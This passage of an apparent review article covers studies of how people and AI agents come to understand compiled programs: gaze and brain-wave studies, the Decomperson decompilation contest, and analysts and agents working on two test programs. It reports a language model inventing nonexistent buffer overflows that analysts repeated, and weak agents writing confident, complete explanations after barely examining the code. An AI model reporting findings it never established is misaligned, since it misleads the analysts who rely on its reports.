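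Walendy and colleagues regard these as distinct patterns. But even the people who began at the danger sign looked longer at the bulb's path, so someone with only the gaze data could have misjudged where they started. The researchers sorted people into the two groups using their speech, and the video when speech wasn't enough.

Participants' speech added to the gaze data by showing whether they were following a signal forward from the switches or working backward from an output. Two coders agreed reasonably well on these two categories (Cohen's kappa of 0.71 and 0.73) but only moderately across all categories (0.51), so the researchers concentrated on the direction of reasoning when they combined speech with gaze. People who commented afterwards produced about 19% more codable statements than those who talked during the task, mostly because they could pause the replay.

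The people who talked during the task said about 96 words a minute on the puzzles without disguised gates, but only 72 on the puzzle with the covert gate. To solve that puzzle, they probably had to stop believing that the gate was what it appeared to be. People who talk while they work may therefore say the least when they are revising a hypothesis.

Watching the replay also led participants to correct their memories. One participant said they had looked at the outputs near the start, but after watching the recording added, "I guess based on where my eyes were, that's not true." Walendy and colleagues suggest that the participant adopted this strategy only in later puzzles and misremembered using it from the beginning.

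The talking and silent groups didn't differ significantly in time taken, number of attempts or number of unnecessary switch clicks. With about twenty people in each group, the study could have missed a modest effect. Fixations averaged 274 milliseconds in the talking group and 267 in the silent group, a tiny difference that is statistically significant only because the researchers compared nearly 67,000 fixations.

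These puzzles are easier to study than binaries. The whole circuit fits on one screen. An analyst scrolls through a binary and jumps between its functions, so the researcher has to work out what was at each point on the screen at each moment. Three switches allow only eight settings, so a participant could try them all. The puzzles also had no beacons, such as error messages or familiar library calls, so participants had to reason from the gates and couldn't guess a circuit's purpose from a name.

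In the diagrams, signals run from left to right, so gaze position gives some indication of the direction of reasoning. Gaze is harder to interpret in a program, because the order of lines on the screen often differs from the order in which they run, and the same line can do different things depending on what is in memory. Real netlists, with thousands or millions of gates, would raise some of the same problems. The finding that talking didn't harm performance may not apply to analysts who have to keep track of changing values in their heads.

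### The same line, seen and missed

A fixation is good evidence that a person looked at something, but it doesn't show what they concluded. In *Human Attention During Localization of Memory Bugs in C Programs*, Smith, Wallace and colleagues (2025) gave 21 programmers bug reports from three large C programs and asked them to find the line that caused each bug without running the code. Even the participants who failed had looked at the faulty line, but they didn't recognise it as the cause.

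Two programmers may look at a line that frees a block of memory already freed elsewhere, one believing that the program frees this memory only there and the other suspecting a second place. A record of that one fixation would not distinguish them. Smith and colleagues found that successful programmers tended to return to the faulty line or spend longer on it. This is somewhat better evidence of suspicion, but programmers who had already found the bug may have gone back only to write down their answer.

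Researchers often infer more from fixations than where a person looked. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), a study of code review, counts a fixation when the eye stays still for more than 200 milliseconds and takes this to mean that the person is actively processing what they see. Even if that is right, a person can process a line without understanding it. The threshold also varies between studies, and Jessup and colleagues used only 60 milliseconds. *From Tokens to Structure* (2026) cites an experiment in which changing the background styling of a code editor changed where novices looked but did not significantly change how well they understood the code.

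Measurements of brain activity have the same problem. In *Decoding Internal Decision Making During Reverse Engineering Tasks*, Marsh, Rego and colleagues (2024) tried to detect when an analyst judges a piece of code relevant or irrelevant. Nine reverse engineers used Ghidra, a free disassembler and decompiler, to search for vulnerabilities while the researchers recorded their gaze, pupils, clicks and brain waves. The researchers looked for the P300, an electrical brain response that occurs about 300 milliseconds after a rare or striking event.

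They trained their detector on the analysts' responses to tones, where it was 96% accurate, and then applied it to the reverse engineering. They interpreted a P300 with high engagement as a sign that the analyst had found something interesting, and a P300 with low engagement as a sign that the analyst had dismissed the code. To check this, they looked for a click followed by scrolling, which they expected from an analyst following up a suspicion. This happened within two seconds of only 2.84% of the high-engagement signals, compared with 0.22% of the others, a statistically significant difference.

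Marsh and colleagues acknowledge that they have no independent record of what the analysts judged, because asking them to press a button each time they made a judgment would have disturbed their work. *CAVA* describes a related system that monitors novices' physiological signals and offers hints when their attention drops. In a trial with nine reverse engineers, such signals could help tell novices from experts without any knowledge of what either group believed about the program.

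There seems to be no eye-tracking study from 2025 or 2026 of analysts reading assembly or decompiled code. *Do Developers Read Type Information?* (2026) notes that most eye-tracking studies of programmers have used Java. *Identifying Effective Program Comprehension Strategies through Gaze Transitions over Syntactic Elements* (2026) uses a technique that could still be useful for binaries. It tracks how a reader's gaze moves between parts of the code's grammatical structure, rather than recording positions on the screen. Researchers could probably apply it directly to decompiled code, which has a similar structure. Assembly has no comparable hierarchy, so they would need to use another unit, such as the basic block.

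## Decomperson: attempts to rebuild the source code

The gaze and brain-wave studies had no independent record of what an analyst believed about the code. Burk, Pagani and colleagues (2022) got one in *Decomperson* by having people write their understanding of a binary as source code, which a compiler then checked. Burk and colleagues call the result perfect decompilation if the same compiler with the same settings turns the new source code into exactly the same assembly as the original.

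Each attempt is therefore a written hypothesis with a mechanical test. The sentence "this function averages a list of integers" doesn't specify what happens when the list is empty, but source code has to do something with an empty list. A match also covers inputs that nobody thought to try, while a debugger shows only what happens on the inputs someone runs. For attempts that don't match, Burk and colleagues measure understanding as the number of assembly lines the two versions share, divided by the number that appear in either.

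The test only works if the analyst has the original compiler. *Decaf* (2026), which uses neural networks for decompilation, notes that researchers can often recover the compiler and its settings from a binary, but that a compiler that is no longer available would still be a problem.

### The contest of November 2020

The tool, also called Decomperson, is a web page with editable source code on the left and the target's assembly on the right. When the user presses "Compile", a server compiles the code and marks the instructions that are missing or extra, usually within two seconds. It replaces memory addresses with labels, because the addresses depend on the layout of the whole program and users can rarely correct them by editing one function. The server saved every submission, and these submissions are the study's data.

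The participants came from a public 24-hour contest with $1,000 in prizes. Of the 425 people who registered, 188 submitted code and 159 got some of it to compile. Most were students or hobbyists, and most played alone. They could choose among 23 small programs in five languages, totalling about 1,300 lines of source code. The binaries still had their function names, which gave some hints. An exact match of the assembly earned full marks, and other attempts earned points for similarity and for passing hidden tests of the program's behaviour.

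The contest produced 35,530 submissions, of which 25,951 compiled. There were 329 exact matches, counting one per team and program, and 91 people matched at least one program.

| Language | Programs | Assembly lines per source line | Submissions | Exact matches | Solving time spent after passing all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 4 | 3.6 | 10,060 | 186 | Not given |
| C++ | 5 | 5.2 | 9,155 | 50 | 27% |
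| Go | 7 | 5.6 | 10,192 | 44 | 45% |
| Rust | 4 | 7.7 | 3,524 | 26 | 51% |
| Swift | 3 | 16.1 | 2,599 | 23 | 31% |

Burk and colleagues note that the number of exact matches falls as assembly lines per source line rise, and conclude that higher-level languages are harder to decompile. C was clearly the easiest, but the ranking of the others by exact matches depends partly on how many programs the contest offered in each language. Swift had 7.7 matches per program, more than Rust (6.5) or Go (6.3), although probably only the most committed players tried Swift.

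### From an outline to single functions

Participants typically began by outlining the whole program, trying to give each function the right inputs and outputs and just enough code to compile. Only 37% of first submissions compiled. Participants then worked on one function until it matched or they got stuck, and moved on to the next. Of the submissions that compiled, excluding Swift, 82% changed a single function, and participants who had just edited a function had about an 80% chance of editing it again next.

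Within a function, people tended to get the branches and loops right early and fix the variable declarations towards the end. They also left most variable renaming until late, when they had a better idea of what the variables were for.

Burk and colleagues see the phases of Votipka's model in this, with the outline as overview and scanning combined, and the work on single functions as focused experimentation. The second comparison is reasonable, but the first is weak because the task itself called for an outline. Code had to compile before it could score, and in some languages the tool couldn't find a function until its inputs had the right types. The starter code also typically listed the functions to rebuild. In the slides for their talk, Burk and colleagues concede that deciding which functions to focus on was not very relevant in the contest.

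In programs with two functions, 75% of the exact solutions began with main. In larger programs, 46% began with main and 29% left it for last. Beginners and experts didn't differ significantly in the order they chose, which Burk and colleagues regard as a matter of taste. RE-Mind also found no reliable link between the route people took through the functions and how fast they worked.

The average submission changed 47 characters, or five lines, and raised the similarity score by 1.5%. Burk and colleagues take this to mean people test one small hypothesis at a time, such as the type of a single variable. However, an edit was almost as likely to lower the score as to raise it, and a lower score doesn't always mean the new hypothesis is wrong. Changing the size of one variable can move everything else the function keeps on the stack, so that every instruction that refers to the stack differs.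 One person who tried the tool before the contest dealt with this by hiding the stack differences until the branches and loops were right.

The paper doesn't report what people did after the score fell, for example how often they undid the change or how long they kept building on a mistake. That is unfortunate, because these snapshots may be the best existing record of analysts revising their beliefs. Burk and colleagues have published the anonymised submissions, so others could still do this analysis.

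### A wrong type in a triangle of numbers

A second contest followed in February 2022 and drew 149 teams, according to CTFtime. The team bsempir0x65 published a log of its attempts. One of the contest's programs, Blaise, prints Pascal's triangle, in which each number is the sum of the two above it. The decompiler labelled the program's variables as 64-bit integers. The team, which knew no C++, attributed this to the decompiler running on a 64-bit system and declared them all as `int`, which holds 32 bits. Its rebuilt program then worked in the team's own small tests.

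The target's assembly contradicts the team's hypothesis in several places:

| Step | In the target | With `int` |
|---|---|---|
| Save a number the user typed | Stores the 64-bit register rax | Stores only its lower half, eax |
| Prepare a division | `cqo`, for a 64-bit division | `cdq`, for a 32-bit division |
| Print a number from the triangle | Calls the printing function for `long` | Calls the printing function for `int` |

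Any of these differences is enough to reject `int`. Running the program would reveal the mistake only if the triangle reached row 30, counting from zero. The program multiplies and then divides to get from one number to the next, and in that row it has to compute 145,422,675 × 16 = 2,326,762,800. An `int` can't hold more than 2,147,483,647.

The team wrote that it had never really looked at the disassembly for this program, and it stopped with a score of 38% after passing three of the five tests. Changing `int` to `long` would have removed the differences in the table but not produced a match, because the team had made other mistakes, such as leaving out a line break after the error message.

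### Time spent on the compiler

In the 2020 contest, people who produced an exact match spent on average 70% of their time passing all the behavioural tests and the rest getting the compiler to produce the same instructions. Burk and colleagues call this last stage "fighting with the compiler" and regard it as the main threat to their method, since an analyst with an ordinary task would have stopped earlier. A contestant raised the same complaint in a university seminar on the paper, and the class suggested comparing the compiler's intermediate code instead (summarised in topicsec's *Decomperson*).

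Hobbyists who rebuild the source code of old video games know that an analyst can fully understand what a function does and still fail to write source code that compiles to the original machine code. ZeldaRET's *Decompiling*, a guide for volunteers working on *The Wind Waker*, describes a function that matches only if the programmer adds a case that has no effect on what the code does. In other functions every instruction is right, but the compiler has put the variables in different registers.

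Some snapshots from this stage therefore contain no hypothesis about the program. People working in Go renamed variables in the hope that the compiler would assign registers differently. A new name in a Decomperson snapshot could therefore reflect an unfounded belief about the compiler, whereas in an ordinary activity log it usually reflects a belief about the code.

Mismatches that remain after the tests pass can still be informative. The only program that nobody matched was julie, a Go program that draws a Julia set fractal. The two leading teams passed all its tests and reached at least 90% similarity. The first-place team had handled a small data structure slightly differently from the original, which for some reason changed how Go assigned registers. The second-place team hadn't realised that the program used Go's built-in complex numbers, and was trying to get the same result with ordinary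 ones. Their scores were similar, although the first team's problem was with the compiler and the second team had misunderstood the code. Both teams resorted to brute force, which inflated the count of Go submissions.

### What experience changed

Beginners did fairly well in C. In the other languages, people with a year or less in security solved far fewer programs each, and people with five or more years of reverse engineering had a clear advantage. Experience made little difference to how often submissions compiled, with rates of 75% for people with at least five years in security and 71% for those with less than two.

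Burk and colleagues think that experienced people quickly recognise which source code produces a familiar pattern in assembly. This fits RE-Mind, in which experts were faster mostly because they understood the relevant code sooner. But the snapshots can't show recognition directly, since they begin only when someone presses "Compile".

Before the contest, 19 of the people who later submitted code said that recreating the source code of a small program would be trivial. Fifteen of them gave up without scoring 50% on any program. Of the 120 people who scored at least 20% on some program, 91 eventually matched one exactly, so most of those who failed did so early. Participants chose to enter the contest and could stop whenever they liked, so these comparisons can't separate ability from persistence.

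### Matching code without knowing what it is for

The log of the 2022 contest also describes an exact match that the team didn't understand. The program reads text and capitalizes some letters, depending on a check of each character. After trying a few words, the team guessed that the check was for letters, but the comparison showed a mismatch. The team then tried a check for digits, which compiled to a test for the value 0x800 where the target tests for 0x2000. It finally pasted in the decompiler's raw expression, `(*__ctype_b_loc())[c] & 0x2000`, and scored 100%, but wrote that it still had "no clue" which function the programmer had used.

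On Linux, 0x2000 in that table marks white space, so the programmer had almost certainly called `isspace`. The program capitalises the first letter of each word. The mechanical test rejected the two wrong guesses, but it then accepted a copy of the expression the team was trying to explain.

Participants could also copy from a decompiler in 2020. Nearly 20% of the attempts to rebuild a C function included a submission that clearly resembled a decompiler's output, but only 6% ended in an exact match that still resembled it. None of the exact matches in other languages resembled decompiler output.

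A match can even fit more than one description of a function. In an online discussion of *Decomp Academy*, a course in decompiling GameCube games, a reader reported passing a lesson on a function called `identity` with a version that takes no input and returns nothing. The name suggests that it should return whatever it receives. On the GameCube's processor, a function receives its first input and returns its result in the same register, so both versions compile to the same single instruction, which ends the function.

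More generally, an exact match can't test an analyst's comments or names for local variables, because the compiler discards both. In the invented data logger, the code would match equally well whether its names and comments described a checksum check or a password check. *Documenting*, a guide from the volunteers who are decompiling *Majora's Mask*, calls decompilation "only the first step". Its example is an already matched function in which a counter usually stays at zero but occasionally climbs and then returns to zero. To find out what the counter is for, the guide follows it to the code that draws the character, where the counter selects one of four images of her eyes. The function therefore makes her blink. Both guides advise volunteers to leave things unnamed rather than risk a wrong name.

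Burk and colleagues have evidence that similarity reflects something about behaviour. After the contest, they wrote tests that the contestants had never seen for individual functions. For the three functions they plot, the correlations between test results and similarity were 0.75, 0.64 and 0.50. This supports using the score to measure whether someone has reproduced what a function does, but not whether they know why the program does it, which malware analysts often have to report. *CODEFUSE-DEBENCH* (2026), a benchmark for decompilers, at least scores readability separately from whether the code compiles and behaves like the original.

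Analysts also seldom need an exact match. *Echo* (2026) notes that most decompilers aim for readable code and don't try to reproduce the original assembly. Burk and colleagues argue that analysts already study the critical parts of a program very closely, and that perfect decompilation merely extends this to a whole small program. But choosing which parts are critical is much of the job, and an exact match rules out the skipping that Bryant's experts described and RE-Mind's logs recorded. Burk and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may not capture the skill of skimming a large binary for the functions that matter.

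AI has since weakened the link between a match and a person's understanding. Koebler (2026), in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, reports that decomp.dev, a website that tracked the progress of game decompilations, is closing because models such as GPT-6 Astra have made them far easier. Its administrator said that counting the matched share of a game had become "a hollow numbers game". According to VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* (2026), the administrator also complained that people were releasing AI-made versions of games without understanding the code. A repeat of the contest would now have to exclude AI models or ask participants to explain what they had matched.

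## Analysts with a language model, and AI agents, on the same two programs

The contestants who used Decomperson mostly had to come up with their own hypotheses about the code. An analyst with a language model can ask for one instead, and then has to judge it. Basque and colleagues published a study of this in February 2026, in which 48 people analysed one program with a model's help and another without it. The model helped novices a lot but experts hardly at all. In October 2026, Doria and colleagues, most of whom had also worked on the earlier study, gave the same two programs to AI agents, which are language models that operate the analysis tools themselves. The best agents understood the programs about as well as the best people, though they moved through the code very differently.

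### Two programs and a checklist

Basque and colleagues first surveyed 153 reverse engineers. A quarter found language models highly advantageous, two thirds found them occasionally useful, and 7% found them unhelpful. The most common use, reported by 64%, was summarizing a function. The researchers built this and five other uses into IDA Pro. Participants could right-click on a function to get a summary, a name for it, names for its variables, the name of any well-known algorithm it implements, documentation for the library functions it calls, or a list of its vulnerabilities. They could also ask their own questions in a chat window.

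Fifty-one of the survey's respondents took part in the experiment. The researchers excluded three because one submitted an empty explanation, one wrote irrelevant text and one broke the rules by running a program. Of the remaining 48, half called themselves experts and averaged six years' experience, and half called themselves novices and averaged two. They worked online, with IDA Pro and its decompiler but no debugger, while the software logged which functions they opened and what they changed. The researchers chose at random which of the two programs came with the language model.

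Each program has 26 functions and a little over 400 lines of source code, and each protects a secret text that only the administrator should be able to read. Participants had to explain in writing how someone could obtain it.

The RPC program is a server that accepts encoded, compressed and encrypted messages. To solve it, an analyst has to find the administrator's name in the code and notice that the key protecting the password comes from random numbers based on the clock, so an attacker can guess it. The analyst also has to work out which commands make the server load the secret and send it back.

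The other program, Secrets, stores encrypted files for several users. Its `show` command lets a user name a file in someone else's folder, so anyone can print a hash of the administrator's key. The key depends on only two bytes, so an attacker can try the 65,536 possibilities until the hash matches.

Two researchers scored each explanation, giving one point for each of these items:

| RPC | Secrets |
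|---|---|
| The operation that reads the secret | The program creates and manages files |
| The administrator's name and password | The files can be encrypted |
| The random numbers depend on the clock | A file named ".shadow" holds a hash for each user |
| The messages are encrypted or hashed | The method of deriving the key is flawed |
| Base64 (writes binary data as text) | `show` can reach other users' folders |
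| Run-length encoding (compresses repeated values) | AES (a standard cipher) |
| TEA (a small cipher) | DJB2 (a simple hash function) |

A fully correct solution earned an eighth point. The two scorers agreed on 753 of 768 decisions, so other people could probably apply the checklist too. But it measures some kinds of understanding better than others. Four of the seven points for RPC are for naming a standard algorithm or mentioning encryption, and a language model can supply all four within minutes, before the participant has any idea how to reach the secret. The checklist also never deducts points, so a false statement lowers the score only if it prevents a fully correct solution.

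### Novices gained and experts did not

Basque and colleagues calculated an understanding rate by dividing each understanding score by the minutes the participant had spent. Novices averaged 0.07 points a minute with the model and 0.04 without it, an increase of about 98% when calculated from the unrounded rates (p = 0.03). With the model, their rate did not differ significantly from the experts'. The experts' rate was slightly higher with the model, but the difference was not significant.

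The paper gives a second figure for novices without the model, 0.06, in a check on whether participants had judged their own expertise correctly. A rise from 0.06 to 0.07 could be no more than about 36%, even allowing for rounding, well short of the reported 98%. The 0.06 is probably an average over both programs, with and without the model. The same check gives average scores of 3.12 for novices and 4.79 for experts, supposedly without help, but these match each group's average over all its explanations to the second decimal. If the rates come from the same combined data, 0.06 makes sense, since the midpoint between 0.04 and 0.07 is 0.055. So 0.04 is the likelier figure for novices without help, and the 98% rise probably stands.

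The rate is an odd measure of understanding, though. Someone who stops after 20 minutes with three points gets 0.15, while someone who works for 90 minutes and earns all eight gets 0.09. Participants decided when they had finished, so a model that made them feel finished sooner would raise their rate even if they understood no more.

The model also seems to have helped mostly with RPC, the program with more standard algorithms to identify. Without the model, scores on the two programs did not differ significantly (p = 0.68), but when the results with and without it are combined, both experts and novices scored more than a point higher on RPC. One novice was astonished that the model recognised Base64 and TEA "almost instantly", and said this left more time for the interesting parts.

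This fits Bryant's view of why less successful analysts get stuck. A novice who has never seen TEA can study its shifts and additions for an hour without forming a guess, and the model provides one. In the experiment by Matzen and colleagues, automatic hints also closed the accuracy gap between less and more experienced participants, and with precise hints the two groups used similar strategies.

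With the language model, experts were more than twice as fast on four functions that implement standard algorithms (TEA, Base64 decoding, run-length encoding and heapsort). But on two custom functions, they took at least three times as long as experts without the model, and they returned to one of these, which handles requests, up to 14 times more often on average.

Basque and colleagues interpret this as experts letting the model recognize routine code and spending their own effort on the unusual code. That is plausible for the standard algorithms, where a name like "Base64" is nearly the whole explanation. It explains less well why experts would need three times as long on the unusual code, since experts working without the model also had to understand it. Perhaps the model's summaries of these functions gave them extra claims to check without settling anything.

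### A buffer overflow that wasn't there

In 20 of the 96 explanations, the participant described something about the program incorrectly. The participant had the model in ten of these cases and not in the other ten. This even split gives no sign that the model caused or prevented errors overall, though with so few cases the study could have missed a fairly large difference. The count also leaves out any wrong beliefs that participants dropped before writing their explanations.

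The errors did differ in kind. Most were misclassifications, in which the participant incorrectly described something that was in the program. Three were fabrications, or descriptions of something that didn't exist, and all three came from participants with the model. Each of the three had asked the model to look for vulnerabilities in a different function of RPC. The model reported a nonexistent buffer overflow each time, and the participant repeated the claim in the explanation. These participants each spent at least 231% more time than average on the function in question.

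Dropping a suspected vulnerability can take a lot of work. In the interviews by Votipka and colleagues, P02V could abandon one only after checking all four paths through a function. The participants in this study also could check their hypotheses only by reading. With a debugger, they could have sent RPC an overlong message and watched whether it overwrote anything. One harmless run wouldn't have ruled out the flaw, but it might have made them doubt it. The rules may therefore have led participants to believe in invented vulnerabilities for longer than they would in ordinary work.

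The extra time has several possible explanations. Brooks expected readers to reinterpret code before giving up a hypothesis, and these three may have been doing that. They may instead have checked the claim carefully and made a mistake. Or they may have already been stuck on the function and asked the model for that reason, in which case the invented flaw was not what slowed them down. Similarly, people who used the vulnerability feature more had lower scores (a correlation of −0.35), but they may have used it more because they were already struggling.

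Some participants rejected what the model told them. One expert reported that it had claimed the program used memory after releasing it, "but it's not". A novice decided after one attempt that it would be better to search for the vulnerability without help. Participants used the vulnerability feature for only 34 of more than 1,500 requests, and it drew more scepticism than any other feature. The explanations can't show how often people rejected an invented flaw, because rejected flaws don't appear in them. Three cases show that an analyst with the code on the screen can adopt a false belief from a machine, but not how often this happens.

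### Asking early and asking late

Basque and colleagues ranked participants by their understanding rate on the program where they had the model, and compared the top ten with the bottom ten. The top ten were five experts and five novices, and the bottom ten included only one expert. The two groups made similar numbers of requests, averaging 29 and 37. But the top ten made 1.7 requests per function, compared with 3.4 for the bottom ten, and asked about half as often about the longer functions.

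Eleven participants generally made all their requests about a function during their first visit to it, and nine of them were in the top ten. Their understanding rate averaged 0.13, compared with 0.08 for all participants. Basque and colleagues conclude that a language model helps most when an analyst starts work on a function.

The evidence for this is weaker than the nine-out-of-ten figure suggests. The researchers classified people by the timing of their last request about a function, so someone who didn't understand the answer and asked again later counts as a late asker, while someone who understood at once counts as an early one. Asking early could therefore be a result of understanding quickly. Returning to a function also takes time, which lowers the rate by definition. To find out whether the timing itself matters, researchers would have to tell some people to ask immediately and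 others to read the code first.

Early asking did no visible harm, which is a little surprising, because an analyst who reads the model's summary before the code starts with a ready-made hypothesis that could easily crowd out others. This may be because 41% of the early askers' requests were for summaries, and an analyst can check the summary of a 30-line function against the decompiled code in a minute or two. One expert called the summaries "hit or miss" but said that it took little effort to see whether one was useful. Checking a reported buffer overflow takes much longer, because the analyst has to trace where the data comes from and how long it can be.

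People who already used language models regularly for reverse engineering made fewer requests than the others (20 per program, compared with 35) and did no better or worse. Basque and colleagues suspect that earlier disappointments had made them cautious. Another expert admitted missing important details because they relied on the model too much to save time.

Participants' impressions of how much the model helped were not very reliable. Experts praised several of its features although their understanding rate had hardly changed. Yang, Grandel and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap in *A Human Study of Automatically Generated Decompiler Annotations*. They gave forty people, three quarters of them students, four short decompiled functions and asked questions such as what a function would return. For each function, participants saw either the decompiler's plain output or a version with variable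 names and types added by DIRTY, a machine-learning tool. These names and types brought no significant improvement, but participants preferred the code that had them. In one function, DIRTY had named a variable "index" when it holds the length of a key, so a reader who trusts the name starts with a false belief about the variable.

Basque and colleagues' study used language models from 2024, with GPT-4o as the default. The models' errors, and the kinds of function they could summarise, are therefore a poor guide to newer models. The main result for experts could also change, since experts would get more help from a model that could explain the custom code as well as the standard algorithms.

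### Nine agents on the same programs

Doria and colleagues tested nine newer models, this time without a human analyst. Each agent worked in IDA Pro through 61 tools, including ones to decompile a function or list its cross-references. Like the human participants, it couldn't run the program. The instructions described the task but suggested no strategy. Each agent analysed each program five times and wrote an explanation every time.

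Another language model, GPT-5.1, graded the explanations on the seven checklist items. Its grades matched the consensus of three human annotators on 94.5% of 200 sampled decisions. For comparison, Doria and colleagues ranked the 48 people on each program by understanding rate and took the top ten. About half of the people ranked for each program had help from a language model, so the top ten may include some of them.

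| Average score out of 7 | RPC | Secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Top ten humans | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| Middle 28 humans | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| Bottom ten humans | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.0 | 2.4 |

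Doria and colleagues counted a model as matching the top humans if the data ruled out a score more than one point below theirs. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 met this criterion on both programs. They took about 11 minutes on each, while the top ten humans took 75 minutes on RPC and 47 on Secrets.

An explanation of Secrets that omits the flaw in the `show` command loses only one point, and an attacker relying on it would have no way in. On these two programs, though, the choice of margin makes little difference, because the three models' averages were either very close to the humans' or above them.

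Some of the weaker agents wrote explanations with almost no basis. Agents scored no points in 17 runs, and in about 70% of these they wrote a complete explanation after at most two useful tool calls. A detailed, confident write-up was therefore no sign that the agent had examined the program. Human write-ups can be wrong too, but an analyst who has spent an hour in a program has usually looked at most of it.

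Other weak agents had trouble finding the relevant code. When Doria and colleagues put all the decompiled code into the prompt, Gemma 4's average on RPC rose from 3.2 to 6.8, matching the top humans. Gemma could evidently understand the code when given all of it, but had not collected it all with the tools. The novices in RE-Mind, by contrast, lost most of their time on code they had in front of them.

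### Could the models have seen the programs before?

The two programs and their source code were public before the developers of some of the models had finished collecting training data. Doria and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out that models had seen them in training. The checklists, the human explanations and the logs were never public, so the models can't have memorised the marking scheme. But a model that had seen the source code would have started with names and comments that the human analysts didn't have.

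Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Reveree*, tested whether models had memorised other reverse-engineering puzzles, where the answer is a hidden text. They gave models only a puzzle's description, not the program, and asked for the answer. Claude Opus 4.7 reproduced 7.4% of the answers from picoCTF, a contest for high school students, word for word. No model did so for a harder set of puzzles. The researchers then renamed harder puzzles that a model had solved and let it try again. Each model solved between 70% and 92% of them again.

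That drop doesn't necessarily mean the models had relied on the names. Each model had made only one attempt at each puzzle, and some of its successes must have been lucky, so it would probably have failed a few on a second attempt even with nothing changed. The tests suggest that the models can solve many puzzles without having memorised them. They are only modestly reassuring about RPC and Secrets, because a model that hasn't memorised an answer may still have memorised how the program works.

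### Seven views of a function, or one

Doria and colleagues compared how the three strong agents and the top ten humans moved through the programs. For this comparison they describe the ten as working without a language model. The table gives the median for each group:

| Measure | Humans, RPC | Agents, RPC | Humans, Secrets | Agents, Secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions seen at least once | 92.6% | 96.3% | 94.1% | 88.2% |
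| Function views that were repeats | 85.6% | 8.0% | 76.8% | 5.9% |
| Moves that were jumps | 6.7% | 82.1% | 31.4% | 73.9% |

A jump is a move between two functions at different depths in the call graph, where neither calls the other. People mostly moved between functions linked by a call, while agents fetched functions from all over the program. Both saw nearly all the functions by the end. A repeat share of 85.6% means about seven views for every function seen, and 8.0% means barely more than one.

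The logs can't show that people revise their beliefs about a function and agents don't. When an agent decompiles a function, the text stays in its context, the material the model can draw on as it works, so the agent can use it again without a logged tool call. A person who has forgotten what a function does has to open it again. The human count therefore includes many visits to refresh memory, while the agent count leaves out any reconsideration that didn't require a new tool call. Some of the humans' extra activity also went into renaming and commenting, which the strong agents never did although they had the tools for it.

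RE-Mind seems to suggest that fewer returns are better, since its experts needed only one look at more blocks than its novices did. But by Doria and colleagues' measure, RE-Mind's counts mean that at least 88% of the experts' block visits were repeats, compared with at least 96% of the novices'. RE-Mind's result and the new one can both be true, because the first compares experts with novices and the second compares people with agents.

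Counting views by function and by block also gives different results for the same behaviour. Suppose an analyst reads the main function as far as a call, opens the called function, returns to read on, and does the same at two more calls. That makes seven function views, three of them repeats, although the analyst may not have read any line twice. A log of blocks would show steady forward progress, except for returns to the blocks that contain the calls.

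The settings differed too. Participants in RE-Mind read smaller programs in assembly, one block at a time, while those in the later study had a decompiler that shows a whole function at once.

In Basque and colleagues' study, people returned more often to longer functions. The correlation between returns and function length was about 0.76 for both experts and novices, and it was almost the same with the language model as without it. People may return mostly because there is more code to keep in mind, in which case the number of returns is a poor measure of skill.

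When Doria and colleagues changed the decompiler tool to return the original source code, the three strong agents opened far fewer functions. Their coverage fell from 89% to 65% on RPC and from 73% to 33% on Secrets, with no loss of understanding. The agents could probably tell from the meaningful names in the source code which functions to skip.

Both programs are small enough for an agent to read in full. Doria and colleagues decompiled 4,000 real programs and measured how many would fit in a model's context of a million tokens (roughly, word fragments). The share that didn't fit ranged from 1.9% for programs that come with Linux to 39.1% for Windows applications. An agent working on a program that doesn't fit would have to choose what to read and what to keep, and might well have to return to functions it has already read, as people do.

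### Agents that reread and agents that test

Among agents, going over the same code again seems to be associated with failure. Benkraouda and colleagues ran nine models from the Claude and GPT-5 families on 88 puzzles. The agents could run the programs, and the system checked each answer they submitted. On the harder puzzles, agents in successful runs moved on from reading the code to writing a script that would compute the answer, while those in failed runs tended to repeat commands and analyse the whole program again. This difference appeared in all nine models.

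Failed runs examined the program's structure about as often as successful runs, but only 46% of them recognised the main algorithm, compared with 76% of the successful ones. Giving failed agents more money or more rounds led only 10% to 15% of them to succeed. This suggests that they were rereading because they didn't understand the code, so the rereading itself may have done little harm. Writing a script also tests a hypothesis about the algorithm, since a wrong hypothesis will normally produce a wrong answer. But an agent needs a fairly specific hypothesis before it can write a script, so the successful runs may already have been ahead.

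Benkraouda and colleagues also tested instructions that required the agent to keep a ledger of the facts it had established and the hypotheses that were still open. On the harder puzzles, two of the four models tested solved more with the ledger than with the standard instructions (Claude Opus 4.7 went from 48% to 55%, and the coding model Codex from 28% to 31%). The other two solved fewer (GPT-5 fell from 39% to 34%, and GPT-5.4 from 34% to 27%). These are differences of two to four puzzles out of about sixty, with one attempt at each, so the ledger may have had no effect. The system also didn't force the agents to keep the ledger up to date.

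## How analysts record tentative beliefs

Human analysts record most of their beliefs by renaming things in the program. Unlike an entry in the ledger that Benkraouda and colleagues asked some agents to keep, a name doesn't show whether the belief behind it is established or still a hypothesis. In the invented data logger example, the analyst could have chosen the name check_body_crc32 after several tests or after a glance at one constant, and a colleague who opened the file later would see the same name either way.

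### What analysts write and where it appears

Disassemblers and decompilers keep the analyst's additions in a project file and leave the binary itself unchanged. Some additions stay where the analyst put them, while others appear all over the program:

| What the analyst writes | Where a reader meets it |
|---|---|
| Name of a function | At the function and wherever the program calls it |
| Name of a local variable | Throughout that function |
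| Type or data structure | In every function where the decompiler applies it |
| Comment | Usually beside one instruction or line |
| Notes | In a separate text file or on paper |
| Report | In a document for colleagues or clients |

P01M, a malware analyst whom Votipka and colleagues interviewed, explained why he renames functions. He was reading code that called a function identified only by its address, so he couldn't tell what the call did. He worked out that the function reads a file and renamed it "read file". After that he could understand the call without opening the function again.

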